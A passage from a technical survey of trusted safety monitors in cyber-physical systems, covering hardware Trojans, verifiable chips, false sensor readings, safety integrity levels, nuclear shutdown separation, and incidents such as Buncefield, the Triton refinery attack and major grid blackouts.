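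The researchers planted malware that would start at 350 milliseconds and push the motor's speed above its limit. Without the preview, the monitor switched to the fallback at 480 milliseconds, when the speed was already close to the limit. With the preview, it switched at 280 milliseconds, 70 milliseconds before the malware started.

The preview can reveal an attack only if the copy behaves like the original. Malware that waits for a command from the supervisory system would stay inactive in the copy, because Lerner had not yet connected the copy to those commands. An attacker who altered only the original's working memory would leave the copy unchanged. The model must also match the plant, and this test used a simulated motor. *A Trusted Autonomic Architecture to Safeguard Cyber-Physical Control Leaf Nodes* (2015), a second Virginia Tech thesis, applied the same kind of design to a rotary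 inverted pendulum. The fallback kept the pendulum stable under simulated attacks on the network and the controller's configuration.

### Parts from untrusted suppliers

All of these designs depend on a chip that somebody else made. A supplier could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that changes the chip's behaviour under certain conditions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers checking AI chips under a treaty, notes that if the designer is untrusted, inspectors must confirm both that the chip matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. The designer may also be able to sign later updates to the chip's built-in software.

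For the first problem, inspectors can take a random sample of chips, strip them down layer by layer and scan them. A modern chip can have 100 layers, but inspectors can save time by working on several chips in parallel and scanning only the parts that matter for security. Wahby and colleagues are less confident in this method because some Trojans alter only the chemical treatment of a few transistors and don't show up in images. Functional tests can miss a Trojan that activates only on a timer or a rare input. Buying the same chip from two factories and comparing the outputs fails if the factories collude, and in 2016 there were only 13 leading-edge factories in the world.

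Another option is to make the trusted part's chip in an older factory that the buyer controls, but older chips perform worse. Multiplying two large numbers takes an estimated 1,000 times as much energy on a chip with 350-nanometre features, a technology from the 1990s, as on a 45-nanometre chip. This would hardly affect a monitor that only compares a pressure with a limit, but it might make heavy numerical work impractical.

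### A slow chip that checks a fast one

For such heavy work, Wahby and colleagues propose that a fast chip from an untrusted factory do the computation and prove to a slow trusted chip that the result is correct. "ASIC" in their title means a chip made for one task.

The computation must consist of layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime such as 2⁶¹ − 1. The check works because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. Suppose the correct outputs are 3 and 5. The straight line with these values at r = 0 and r = 1 is 3 + 2r. If the fast chip falsely reports 3 and 6, its line is 3 + 3r, and the two lines agree only at r = 0. A value of r chosen at random from more than two billion billion possibilities will almost certainly expose the difference.

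The trusted chip can't calculate the correct line without doing the whole computation, so it sends the fast chip a series of random challenges. The answers reduce the claim about the last layer to a claim about the layer before it. The two chips repeat this for each layer until they reach a claim about the inputs, which the trusted chip can check directly because it has the inputs. If the original output was wrong, the claim about the inputs will almost certainly be wrong too. For a computation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations, the chance of accepting a wrong output is below one in a thousand trillion, according to the formula in *Verifiable ASICs*.

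Wahby and colleagues compared the energy use, chip area and speed of the pair with those of a single trusted chip that does the whole computation. The pair performed better only if the trusted factory's technology was more than a decade behind the untrusted factory's and the computation had tens of thousands of operations. For the number theoretic transform, a calculation common in signal processing, the pair was competitive at 1,024 points and two to three times better at larger sizes. For a cryptographic operation on elliptic curves, it was about twice as good when several hundred ran in parallel.

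The gains are modest partly because the trusted chip still has to process every input and output. By the formula for its workload, checking the 20-layer computation takes about 100,000 multiplications, compared with about 164,000 for doing the whole computation if half of the operations are multiplications. The two chips together also use orders of magnitude more resources than an unchecked fast chip.

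This comparison leaves out the work of preparing the random challenges, which a trusted party has to generate in advance and deliver on a hard drive. At 10,000 computations a second, a 10-terabyte drive would last about a day. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) call the daily delivery "preposterous" in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* and present a system whose savings also cover the preparation. It breaks even at about 30 identical computations running in parallel, but it still needs a large technology gap between the factories.

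Few monitors meet these conditions. The example plant's monitor needs only a handful of operations, so the trusted chip might as well do them itself. Comparisons, which every trip depends on, also take many additions and multiplications to express. The proof shows only that the fast chip ran the specified program correctly, so the resulting command could still be unsafe for the plant. The method would suit a large, fixed calculation, such as processing a sensor's signals, with an ordinary monitor still checking the commands. The trusted chip would also need a fail-safe in case the fast one sent a false proof or stopped responding.

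### False measurements

Even a perfectly isolated monitor can receive false readings. It can reject impossible ones, such as a level above the top of the tank. It can also compare readings with what a model of the plant predicts from the commands that have taken effect. With the inlet valve of the example tank fully open, the level should rise by 0.02 metres a second. A reading that stays at 5 metres will be a metre too low after 50 seconds, and the monitor can close the valve well before then. The same comparison exposes a replay of old readings, unless the commands at the time of the recording match the present ones.

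An attacker can still hide a false reading within the model's margin of error. If the monitor's inflow estimate is accurate only to within 5 percent, the monitor has to accept a reading that rises 5 percent more slowly than expected. If the tank fills from empty, this reading reaches the trip point of 9.63 metres when the true level is 10.14 metres, which is above the 10-metre limit.

On an unstable plant, an attacker can defeat the comparison even if the model is perfect. Suppose the sensor of the plant x′ = x + u reports x + b, where b is a false offset. If b′ = b, the offset grows just as a real deviation would, so the reports fit the model exactly. An attacker can start with an offset of −0.01, which is too small to notice if the sensor is accurate only to 0.05. If the controller keeps the reported value at zero, the true x passes 1 after 4.6 seconds, and the plant can no longer be recovered.

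As a partial safeguard, Lerner's motor monitor uses a model to calculate the motor's speed from the commands. It starts the fallback if either the calculated or the measured speed leaves its limits, so a normal-looking measurement can't hide a dangerous command. But a model drifts from the real plant unless the monitor corrects it with measurements, and false measurements make the model wrong too.

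A separate sensor helps if the attacker can't reach it. A second level gauge in the tank, with its own cable to the monitor, would show the true level whatever the first one reported. But if the two disagree, the monitor can't tell which is wrong and has to shut the valve, so every sensor fault causes a trip. With three gauges, the monitor can use the middle value, which stays close to the true level as long as only one gauge is wrong.

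Three identical gauges on one network can suffer a common-cause failure, in which a single weakness disables several components that were meant to be independent. Engineers can reduce this risk by using gauges that work on different principles, such as a radar gauge at the top of the tank and a pressure gauge at the bottom. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve can add protection that involves no software.

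Using sensors that work on different principles also helps when the cables are secure but a sensor gets a misleading signal from its surroundings. The rover's monitor relied on the lidar alone because distances estimated from camera images are less accurate. A laser beam can pass through glass, so the monitor might let the rover drive into a glass door that an ultrasonic sensor would detect.

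## Shutdown systems in process plants and nuclear stations

Process plants and nuclear stations have kept their safety systems apart from their control systems for decades. Their engineers assume that a trusted safety system will sometimes fail, so they calculate how often it may do so.

### Two systems side by side

In a refinery or chemical plant, the basic process control system holds levels, pressures and temperatures at their set points. The safety instrumented system (SIS) beside it acts only when a measurement reaches a trip point, and then shuts down part of the plant. In this split design, the control system is the untrusted controller and the SIS is the trusted part.

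An SIS carries out one or more safety functions, each of which needs a sensor, a logic solver (usually a PLC built for safety work) and a final element such as a valve. For the example tank in the earlier sections, the safety function would use a level gauge, a logic solver that compares the reading with the trip point of 9.63 metres, and a valve that closes the inlet. The logic solver is the monitor, and the only fallback action is closing the valve.

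Because trips are expensive, some plants try a milder response first. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives an example in a company podcast recorded in January 2025. In a fired heater, a flame heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the SIS cuts off the fuel. Operators then have to purge the firebox and relight the burners, which can disrupt the rest of the plant. Since the tubes often last many minutes or hours without flow, some companies delay the trip and have the control system turn the flame down to its minimum. If the flow returns in time, the heater does not have to shut down.

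### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. Both rely on independent layers of protection, but IEC 61511 does not require complete physical separation. Operators who choose not to qualify their control system to the standard must keep the safety instrumented system (SIS) separate and independent enough that the control system can't compromise its integrity.

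The two systems also can't share a device whose failure could both create the need for a trip and prevent the trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. If the example tank had only one level gauge and that gauge stuck at 5 metres, the control system would keep filling the tank, and the SIS would never receive a reading above the trip point.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) quotes these rules in *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a warning to fuel terminals. HSE had investigated a unit whose overfill protection, overheating protection and emergency shutdown all depended on the control system. When the control system failed, it left the inlet and outlet valves open. Liquid ran through the unit and out of its air stack, and none of the three protections could stop it.

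The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide for plant owners, distinguishes four ways of arranging the two systems:

| Arrangement | What the control system and SIS share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing; they often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation |
| Common | The logic solver itself |

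In 2017 integrated systems were becoming more common, but few plants ran both functions in one logic solver. All four arrangements can have independent certification to IEC 61508, so a certificate doesn't show how separate the systems are. The guide warns that the risk of cyberattack grows with integration. Standards Malaysia's version of the guidance, *MS 61511-2:2011* (2011), had already added that the two networks should be independent, because the control network allows connections to the company's business network.

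Buying the control and shutdown systems from separate suppliers doesn't guarantee that they are independent. The 61508 Association notes that buyers of air-gapped systems get only an implicit assurance that the two designs don't share a weakness. A supplier of an integrated system has to address shared weaknesses explicitly, for instance by using different hardware and software in the two logic solvers. But with an integrated system, the same team is more likely to design and maintain both systems, and can make the same mistake in each.

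### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of how rarely a safety function may fail. If the plant seldom needs the function, the grade depends on the average probability that it will fail when needed. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the grade can depend on the number of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the bands in IEC 61511:

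| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety function can be broken for months without anyone noticing. A valve that has seized open, for example, looks the same as a working valve that happens to be open. Staff find such failures with a proof test, in which they operate the function on purpose. Suppose undetected dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and the tests are a time T apart. The probability that the function has failed is zero just after a test and rises to about λT just before the next one, so its average is

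λT/2.

At 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the function fails about once in 57 years. Testing it every year (8,760 hours) gives an average failure probability of 0.0088, which is in the SIL 2 band. If staff test it only every three years, the probability rises to 0.026 and the same equipment drops to SIL 1.

Engineers can estimate the probability that a shutdown system fails when needed by adding the probabilities for its sensor, logic solver and valve, as long as these are small. Lundteigen and colleagues use hypothetical but realistic rates of 1, 0.1 and 3 failures per million hours for the three components. With yearly tests, the total probability is 0.018. The valve accounts for 73 percent of this and the logic solver for only 2 percent, so a more reliable logic solver would make almost no difference.

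Valves are also hard to test, because closing one completely may stop the plant. Staff can instead move it partway while the plant runs, which shows whether it sticks but not whether it closes tightly. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year in a plant that shuts down every four years. With a full test only at each shutdown, the valve's average failure probability is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months cuts it to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 0.014, because the faults they miss can stay hidden for up to four years.

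### Adding a second channel

Engineers can add a second channel, with its own sensor, logic solver and valve, so that either channel can shut the plant down. If the channels failed independently and staff tested them at the same time, the average probability that both had failed would be (λT)²/3. For the function with 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour and yearly tests, this is 0.0001, about 86 times lower than for one channel.

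Real channels share weaknesses. Both sensors may clog with the same deposit, or a technician may miscalibrate both on the same day. If β is the share of failures that disable both channels at once, the average becomes approximately

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With β = 5 percent, the first term is 0.00009 and the second is 0.00044. The total, 0.00053, is only about 17 times better than a single channel, and common-cause failures make up 83 percent of it. A third channel with the same shared weaknesses would reduce the total only to 0.00044. Reducing β to 2 percent would almost halve it, to 0.00027. Using different kinds of sensor or separate maintenance teams can therefore help more than adding another identical channel.

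### How the claim depends on the controller

The accident rate depends on how often the plant needs the safety function as well as on how often the function fails. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. If demands are rare,

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the example tank's safety function has a failure probability of 0.0088, and the controller lets the level reach the trip point once in 50 years. The tank will overflow about once in 5,700 years. If the company then installs a controller that fills the tank closer to the limit and lets the level reach the trip point once in five years, the tank will overflow about once in 570 years. That is ten times as often, although the SIS has not changed and still meets SIL 2.

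The safety claim therefore depends on the untrusted controller only through its demand rate. The proofs for Simplex designs described earlier don't depend on this rate, because they assume the trusted part always works. Once engineers allow for failures in the trusted part, they also have to limit how often the controller relies on it and check the actual number of demands against that limit.

IEC 61511 also lets engineers count a protective action by the control system, such as turning down the heater's flame, but they may not claim that it reduces the risk by more than a factor of 10. If the heater loses its flow once a year and the control system fails to turn down the flame one time in ten, the SIS has to act once in ten years. Its failure probability is 0.0088, so the tubes overheat about once in 1,140 years. If a fault in the control system caused the loss of flow, engineers can't rely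 on the same system to respond, and the tubes overheat about once in 114 years. Marszal explains that the standard allows at most two elements of an accident scenario to involve the control system. The committee thought a limit of one would be too restrictive.

A function that has to act more than once a year is in IEC 61511's high-demand mode, where multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand can give the wrong accident rate. If the controller caused a trip every month, this formula would predict an overflow every nine and a half years. But the function fails only once in 57 years on average, and each failure can lead to at most one accident if staff repair the function after every accident. With monthly demands and yearly tests, about nine in ten failures lead to an accident before a test can reveal them. The accident rate is then close to the failure rate,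 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The same equipment with the same yearly tests is in the SIL 2 band if demands are rare.

For this reason, HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1. In high-demand mode, IEC 61511 permits either measure but gives no guidance on which to use. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the usual dividing line between low-demand and high-demand mode somewhat arbitrary.

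The choice can decide whether a design passes. Lundteigen and colleagues consider a safety function that opens the outlet of a gas drum two to five times a year, with a mechanical device as a further backup. At two demands a year, the function may have a failure probability of at most 0.005, which requires 3.6 tests a year. At 20 demands a year, it would need 36 tests. To make the accident rate ten times lower, the company would need 36 tests a year at two demands and 359 at 20. Such frequent tests would wear out the equipment, so the researchers suggest partly counting each successful trip as a test.

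By the other measure, the function has 0.036 dangerous failures a year, but the drum's accident target allows only 0.01. The formula for this measure doesn't include the test interval, so the design would miss the target however often staff tested it. IEC 61511 also requires a SIL 2 function in high-demand mode to keep working after one component fails, but requires no such redundancy in low-demand mode.

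### The Darlington shutdown systems

Failure rates and proof tests work for hardware that wears out, but not for programming errors, which are there from the start. Engineers instead rely on keeping the software small enough to verify.

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two shutdown systems, separate from the control system and from each other. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) reports that the shutdown software has 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, while the control software has more than 500,000. The control system has to keep a constantly changing chain reaction stable while producing as much power as possible. Most of the shutdown software only compares measurements, such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow, with fixed limits. The rest is simple timers, sensor calibrations and basic hysteresis.

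A trip normally runs to completion once it has started. The software therefore doesn't need rules for cancelling a half-finished shutdown or returning control to the other system, problems that took up a good deal of the Simplex research. The safety analysis is also simpler, because analysts can assume that every trip finishes. The station loses production after an unnecessary trip, but letting trips finish keeps the trusted part small.

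Wassyng and colleagues argue that dividing one program into modules can't achieve the same reduction, because the modules still have to work together and much of the complexity moves into the connections between them. If the shutdown system has no connection to the control system, engineers can verify it without considering the control software. Wassyng and colleagues also argue that verification effort grows exponentially with a program's size.

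Much of this is reasoning from experience rather than measurement. Wassyng and colleagues concede that lines of code are a crude measure of complexity and that nobody has found a better one. The simple limits also come from complicated calculations of how the reactor behaves, and proving those calculations correct remains a research problem. Separating shutdown from control doesn't remove the need for the calculations or the proof, but it keeps that work out of the program that has to act in an emergency.

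The case for physical separation over separation in software is that it is easier to demonstrate. Two systems can exchange data only if something connects them, and an inspector can see a cable or confirm that there is none. Proving that two programs on the same computer can't affect each other is much harder, and someone has to prove it again whenever the control software changes. Separate equipment also reduces common-cause failures and gives some protection against sabotage.

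Canadian rules require complete separation of safety and control systems in nuclear stations, but Wassyng and colleagues report that manufacturers have pressed for this requirement to be relaxed. Some wanted to combine the two systems and even connect plant management and billing software to them. Others wanted the redundant systems to communicate with one another to save parts. Wassyng and colleagues see no benefit except lower cost, and doubt that the savings would last, because a small separate system should need fewer corrections over its lifetime. The 61508 Association is less strict about process plants. It accepts that a shared logic solver may have advantages in some circumstances, but says that sharing one may require significant extra technical and organisational measures.

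### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank could hold 6 million litres. It had a gauge that showed the fuel level in the control room, and an independent high-level switch that was supposed to close the pipeline valves if the tank became too full.

*Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the Competent Authority (the two regulators responsible for major hazards), gives the sequence of events. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. All three of its alarms used the same reading, so none of them sounded, and the supervisors were relying on the alarms to know when to act. The switch also failed. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof, forming a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the cloud exploded, shortly after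 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but more people might have been hurt if it had not been early on a Sunday.

The switch had a test lever that was kept horizontal in normal operation. Raising it simulated a full tank. The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and staff tested those switches by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch like the one at Buncefield, lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not explained this to the installers, who apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering. They left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in the disabled position or drop into it.

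The formula λT/2 assumes that every test leaves the equipment working. If staff leave a switch disabled after one test in 100, they add 0.01 to its failure probability, which is more than the 0.0088 from hardware failures in the earlier example. Testing more often doesn't reduce this added probability. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on staff remembering the padlock.

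The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Staff sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always record the fault. If only one in ten such failures had let the tank fill to the switch, the switch would have faced five demands a year. A fault in the control equipment would then have put the switch in high-demand mode.

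The gauge and switch failed for different mechanical reasons, so separating them prevented a shared equipment fault. But the same contractor maintained both, and managers didn't track the reliability of either. In 2004 they knowingly kept Tank 912 in use for about three months with a switch that wasn't working, and a neighbouring tank ran without a switch for at least nine months. The regulators point out that each device's unreliability increased the reliance on the other, and that management never examined the two problems together. A calculation that treated the gauge and switch as independent would have missed this common cause.

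The supervisors also had little control over the pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Their computer screen showed an emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm if the reading stayed still while the tank was filling. The last section described this comparison with a model as a defence against false measurements.

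Regulators, industry and trade unions worked out the response together. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* calls for automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge and meets IEC 61511. Sites have to test every element of it often enough to maintain its safety integrity level, since a switch can sit idle for long periods and develop unnoticed faults. The receiving depot must also be able to stop the flow without relying on staff or communications elsewhere.

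### The 2017 attack on a Saudi plant

The trusted part at Buncefield failed through neglect. In 2017, attackers deliberately disabled, or tried to disable, a refinery's SIS by breaking into the refinery's systems and installing malware, later named Triton. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia, and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex. JPT's *Malware Attack Forces Oil and Gas Cybersecurity and Process Safety To Converge* reports that the plant was the first known victim of malware written specifically for process safety systems.

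US prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute over the attack. The indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the attackers wanted to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared to be running normally. That would have allowed them to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault that led the SIS to shut the refinery down twice. Prosecutors say that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to get into their owner's computers.

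An SIS that shuts the plant down when it detects a fault in itself gives some protection against a clumsy attack, as it did at this refinery. A more careful attacker might have avoided triggering the fault, leaving the SIS in place but unable to protect the plant.

The attack also shows a limit of the SIL calculations, which assume that failures happen at random. In the tank example, the level reaches the trip point once in 50 years, and the safety function is out of order 0.9 percent of the time, so the two rarely coincide. Attackers who control both systems can disable the SIS first and then drive the plant past its limits. Valves that fail less often do not make a SIL 3 function harder to attack than a SIL 1 function, and a second channel adds little protection if the same malware can reach both channels.

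JPT's article concludes that companies have to treat process safety and control system security as a single problem. How the control and safety systems are arranged is therefore also a security decision. The 61508 Association advises putting the SIS in its own network zone behind firewalls, which isn't possible when control and safety functions run in one logic solver.

### Revision of the standards

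Neither standard has had a new edition since the attack. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A draft of the third edition went out for comment in 2025, and The 61508 Association (*Standards Development*) expects publication in early 2027. The draft of IEC 61508-2, which covers hardware, adds requirements on common-cause failures. For deliberate attacks, the draft of IEC 61508-1 sets requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis, and refers engineers to the separate IEC 62443 series on industrial security. For process plants, the IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of the main requirements, with a 2017 amendment.

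## Protection in power grids and railways

The safety system of a chemical plant can protect people by stopping the plant. Railways can likewise stop a train, which is safe while stationary as long as the signals keep other trains away from it. Stopping a power grid is not safe, because hospitals and water pumps would lose power. The grid's trusted parts therefore have to disconnect faulty equipment while everything else keeps running.

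### The braking curve

On a train with automatic train protection, the untrusted controller is usually the driver. On some lines software drives the train, and the protection system supervises it in the same way, so the driving software does not need a safety claim as strong as the protection system's. Equipment on the track sends the onboard computer the location where the train must stop. The computer then calculates the last point at which the emergency brake could still stop the train in time.

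For a train with speed v, deceleration a and a delay t before the brakes act, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a).

At 40 metres per second (144 km/h), with a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared and a delay of 5 seconds, the train covers 200 metres before the brakes act and 1,143 metres while braking, or about 1,340 metres in all. The same calculation gives the highest safe speed at each distance from the stopping point: 34 metres per second at 1,000 metres, 23 at 500 and 9 at 100. Plotted against distance, these speeds form a braking curve, which is the edge of the recoverable region. On a downhill slope of 1 in 100, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.1 metres per second squared, and the train needs about 1,530 metres to stop.

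The European Train Control System (ETCS) repeats this calculation several times a second. *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the EU's railway agency, ERA, lists the pessimistic assumptions behind it. The train may be going faster than its speedometer shows, it may still be accelerating while the brakes build up force, and the brakes may be weaker than normal. In ERA's example of a high-speed train, the allowances for brake variation and wet rails cut the assumed deceleration to about 72 percent of its nominal value. The company that manages the track chooses how cautious the allowance for brake variation must be. In this example, the brakes have a one-in-a-billion chance of doing worse than assumed on dry rails.

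### Advice first, then the brakes

ERA distinguishes between two roles of ETCS. ETCS advises the driver, and it also acts as what ERA calls the "parachute", commanding the emergency brake at the point where it "will bypass the human in charge".

In ERA's example, a high-speed train is travelling at 300 km/h towards a stopping point. When it is 7,513 metres away, the display prompts the driver to brake. The driver has 9 seconds, or 750 metres, to respond before the train exceeds the permitted speed. If the driver does nothing, the system gives a more visible and audible warning, and after another 4 seconds it commands the emergency brake, with 6,430 metres to go. Some trains apply the ordinary service brake first, because frequent emergency braking damages the train and the track. ERA (2024) calculates the same limits under a newer version of the specification.

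Only the second role carries the strict safety claim. The onboard equipment may fail to command necessary braking at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or about once in 114,000 years of operation, which is the strict end of the SIL 4 band. ERA warns readers not to confuse this figure with the reliability of the brakes themselves; even a perfect monitor can't stop a train in time if its brakes are weaker than the braking curve assumes.

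The margins reduce track capacity. At 300 km/h, a train must stay at least 7,513 metres, or 90 seconds, behind the one ahead to avoid its driver being told to brake. Poor information about the brakes makes the margins larger. For a three-coach train at 160 km/h, ERA calculates this distance as 2,107 metres with detailed data on the brakes, and 2,464 metres if the computer has to estimate the braking from a single percentage that staff enter before departure.

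### Relays and security limits

In a power grid, the simple trusted part is faster than the complex controller it guards against. A protective relay measures the current or voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when the reading passes a set threshold. The controller, which consists of the scheduling software and market that decide which power stations run, works over minutes or hours.

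A relay protects a piece of equipment, such as a line or a generator, and has no information about whether the rest of the grid depends on that equipment. Many line relays divide voltage by current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms. Both a short circuit and a heavy load at low voltage make this value low. If phase angles are ignored, a 345-kilovolt line carrying 1,000 megawatts has an apparent impedance of 345²/1,000, or 119 ohms. If the load rises to 1,500 megawatts and the voltage drops by a tenth, the apparent impedance falls to 64 ohms. A relay set to trip below 88 ohms would then disconnect a line that has no fault when the grid depends on it most.

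Operators protect the grid as a whole with security limits. The usual rule, called N-1, is that the grid must survive the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. Suppose five identical lines share a flow equally, and the relay on each trips above 375 megawatts. Together the lines could carry 1,875 megawatts, but if one then failed, each of the other four would carry 469 megawatts and trip. The N-1 rule therefore limits the five lines to 1,500 megawatts, which four can carry without tripping.

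This slow trusted layer sets limits for a faster system to follow, like the operator who sets a filling rate once a shift. But after a line fails, the old limits are no longer safe. Four lines together carrying 1,500 megawatts are exactly at their settings, and until the operators reduce the flow to 1,125, the next failure will bring down the other three. The software that recalculates the limits typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes or after an event, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026).

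The 375-megawatt setting comes from a real case described in *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report on the 2003 blackout, which also reviews earlier ones. In November 1965, a backup relay opened one of five lines from an Ontario power station because the load had exceeded that setting. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds, the disturbance spread, and 30 million people lost power. The relay had acted as set, but the operators didn't know the setting, so they couldn't make sure the load stayed below it.

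### August 2003

The 2003 blackout began slowly. BTW Media, summarising the official chronology, reports that the alarm system of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at about 14:14. At 15:05:41 the company lost its first 345-kilovolt line after the line touched a tree. Over the next hour more lines failed, the remaining ones took over their load, and the voltage fell. The operators had time to reduce the load, but without alarms they didn't understand how weak the grid had become.

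At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line in Ohio, although the line had no short circuit. High current and low voltage had together brought the apparent impedance below the relay's setting, as in the example above. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the reliability organisation NERC, treats this trip as the event that let the failures spread beyond northeastern Ohio.

From then on, the relays controlled events. The Task Force mapped ten moments in the cascade, six of them within the eight seconds from 16:10:37 to 16:10:45. As lines tripped, the grid broke into islands in which generation and demand did not match. Power stations then disconnected to avoid damage, which made the mismatch worse. By 16:13 the cascade was essentially complete. The Task Force's earlier *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts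 of demand.

Some islands survived, including one in western New York supported by large hydroelectric stations. It kept supplying about 5,700 megawatts and became the base for restoring the rest of the grid. New England also separated and kept running, but its voltage first rose too high, and relays disconnected equipment that supports the voltage. The voltage then fell when customers' machines restarted. By 16:40, operators had manually cut off about 500 megawatts of demand, which helped stabilise the area.

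Cutting power to some customers to keep it on for the rest is the closest thing a grid has to a fallback controller. Done in time, it can contain a disturbance. On 2 July 1996, a fault in Idaho led to a blackout for 2 million people in the western United States. Similar conditions returned the next day, but an operator cut demand as the voltage began to fall, and the disturbance went no further.

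After 2003, engineers changed some relay settings. The Task Force reports that Consumers Power reduced one setting on the lines into a Michigan substation from 88 to 55 ohms. The overloaded line in the example, at 64 ohms, would stay connected with the new setting. But the relay then covers a shorter distance and may fail to detect a remote fault that it used to back up. NERC also found that companies had not consistently used the available protection technology to slow or stop a cascade. The Task Force's main demand, in the letter presenting its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*, was mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Congress gave such rules legal force in 2005.

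### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the loss of each power station raised the voltage for the others, whereas in 2003 the loss of each line had overloaded other lines. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it. The disconnection also left the long lines that had carried the plant's output more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further.

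Shortly after noon, the grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, and both measures raised the voltage. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator also called for a gas-fired station that could help control it. The station needed an hour and a half to start and would have been ready at 14:00. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official European investigation, gives the main disconnections:

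| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | |

Red Eléctrica counts only 834 megawatts in the third group, though it suspects that more was lost. By 12:33:24 the system had collapsed.

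The automatic defences worked as designed but did not help. When the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, relays disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps, then other customers as it fell further. Disconnecting demand is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it also raises the voltage, and excess voltage was causing the power stations to disconnect. Meanwhile, a direct-current link set to deliver constant power kept exporting 1,000 megawatts to France until the last seconds.

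Whether the individual trips were correct is disputed. Just before the first one, the voltage on the grid side of the transformer was 417.9 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica calls the trip incorrect because this was below Spain's operating limit of 435 kilovolts. It also suggests that the transformer, which adjusts its voltage ratio in steps, may not yet have adjusted to the rising voltage, so the voltage on the plant's side could have been too high. The relay would then have responded correctly to its own measurement while the grid was still within its limits.

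Other trips are harder to excuse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report, says that some generators had settings below the required level and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, says that conventional power stations failed to absorb the reactive power they were obliged to. EPRI, whose review was paid for by the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa, points to repeated overvoltages before that day and to the number of voltage-controlling power stations scheduled, which was the lowest of 2025. ENTSO-E's panel, led by experts from unaffected countries, found problems on both sides and no single cause.

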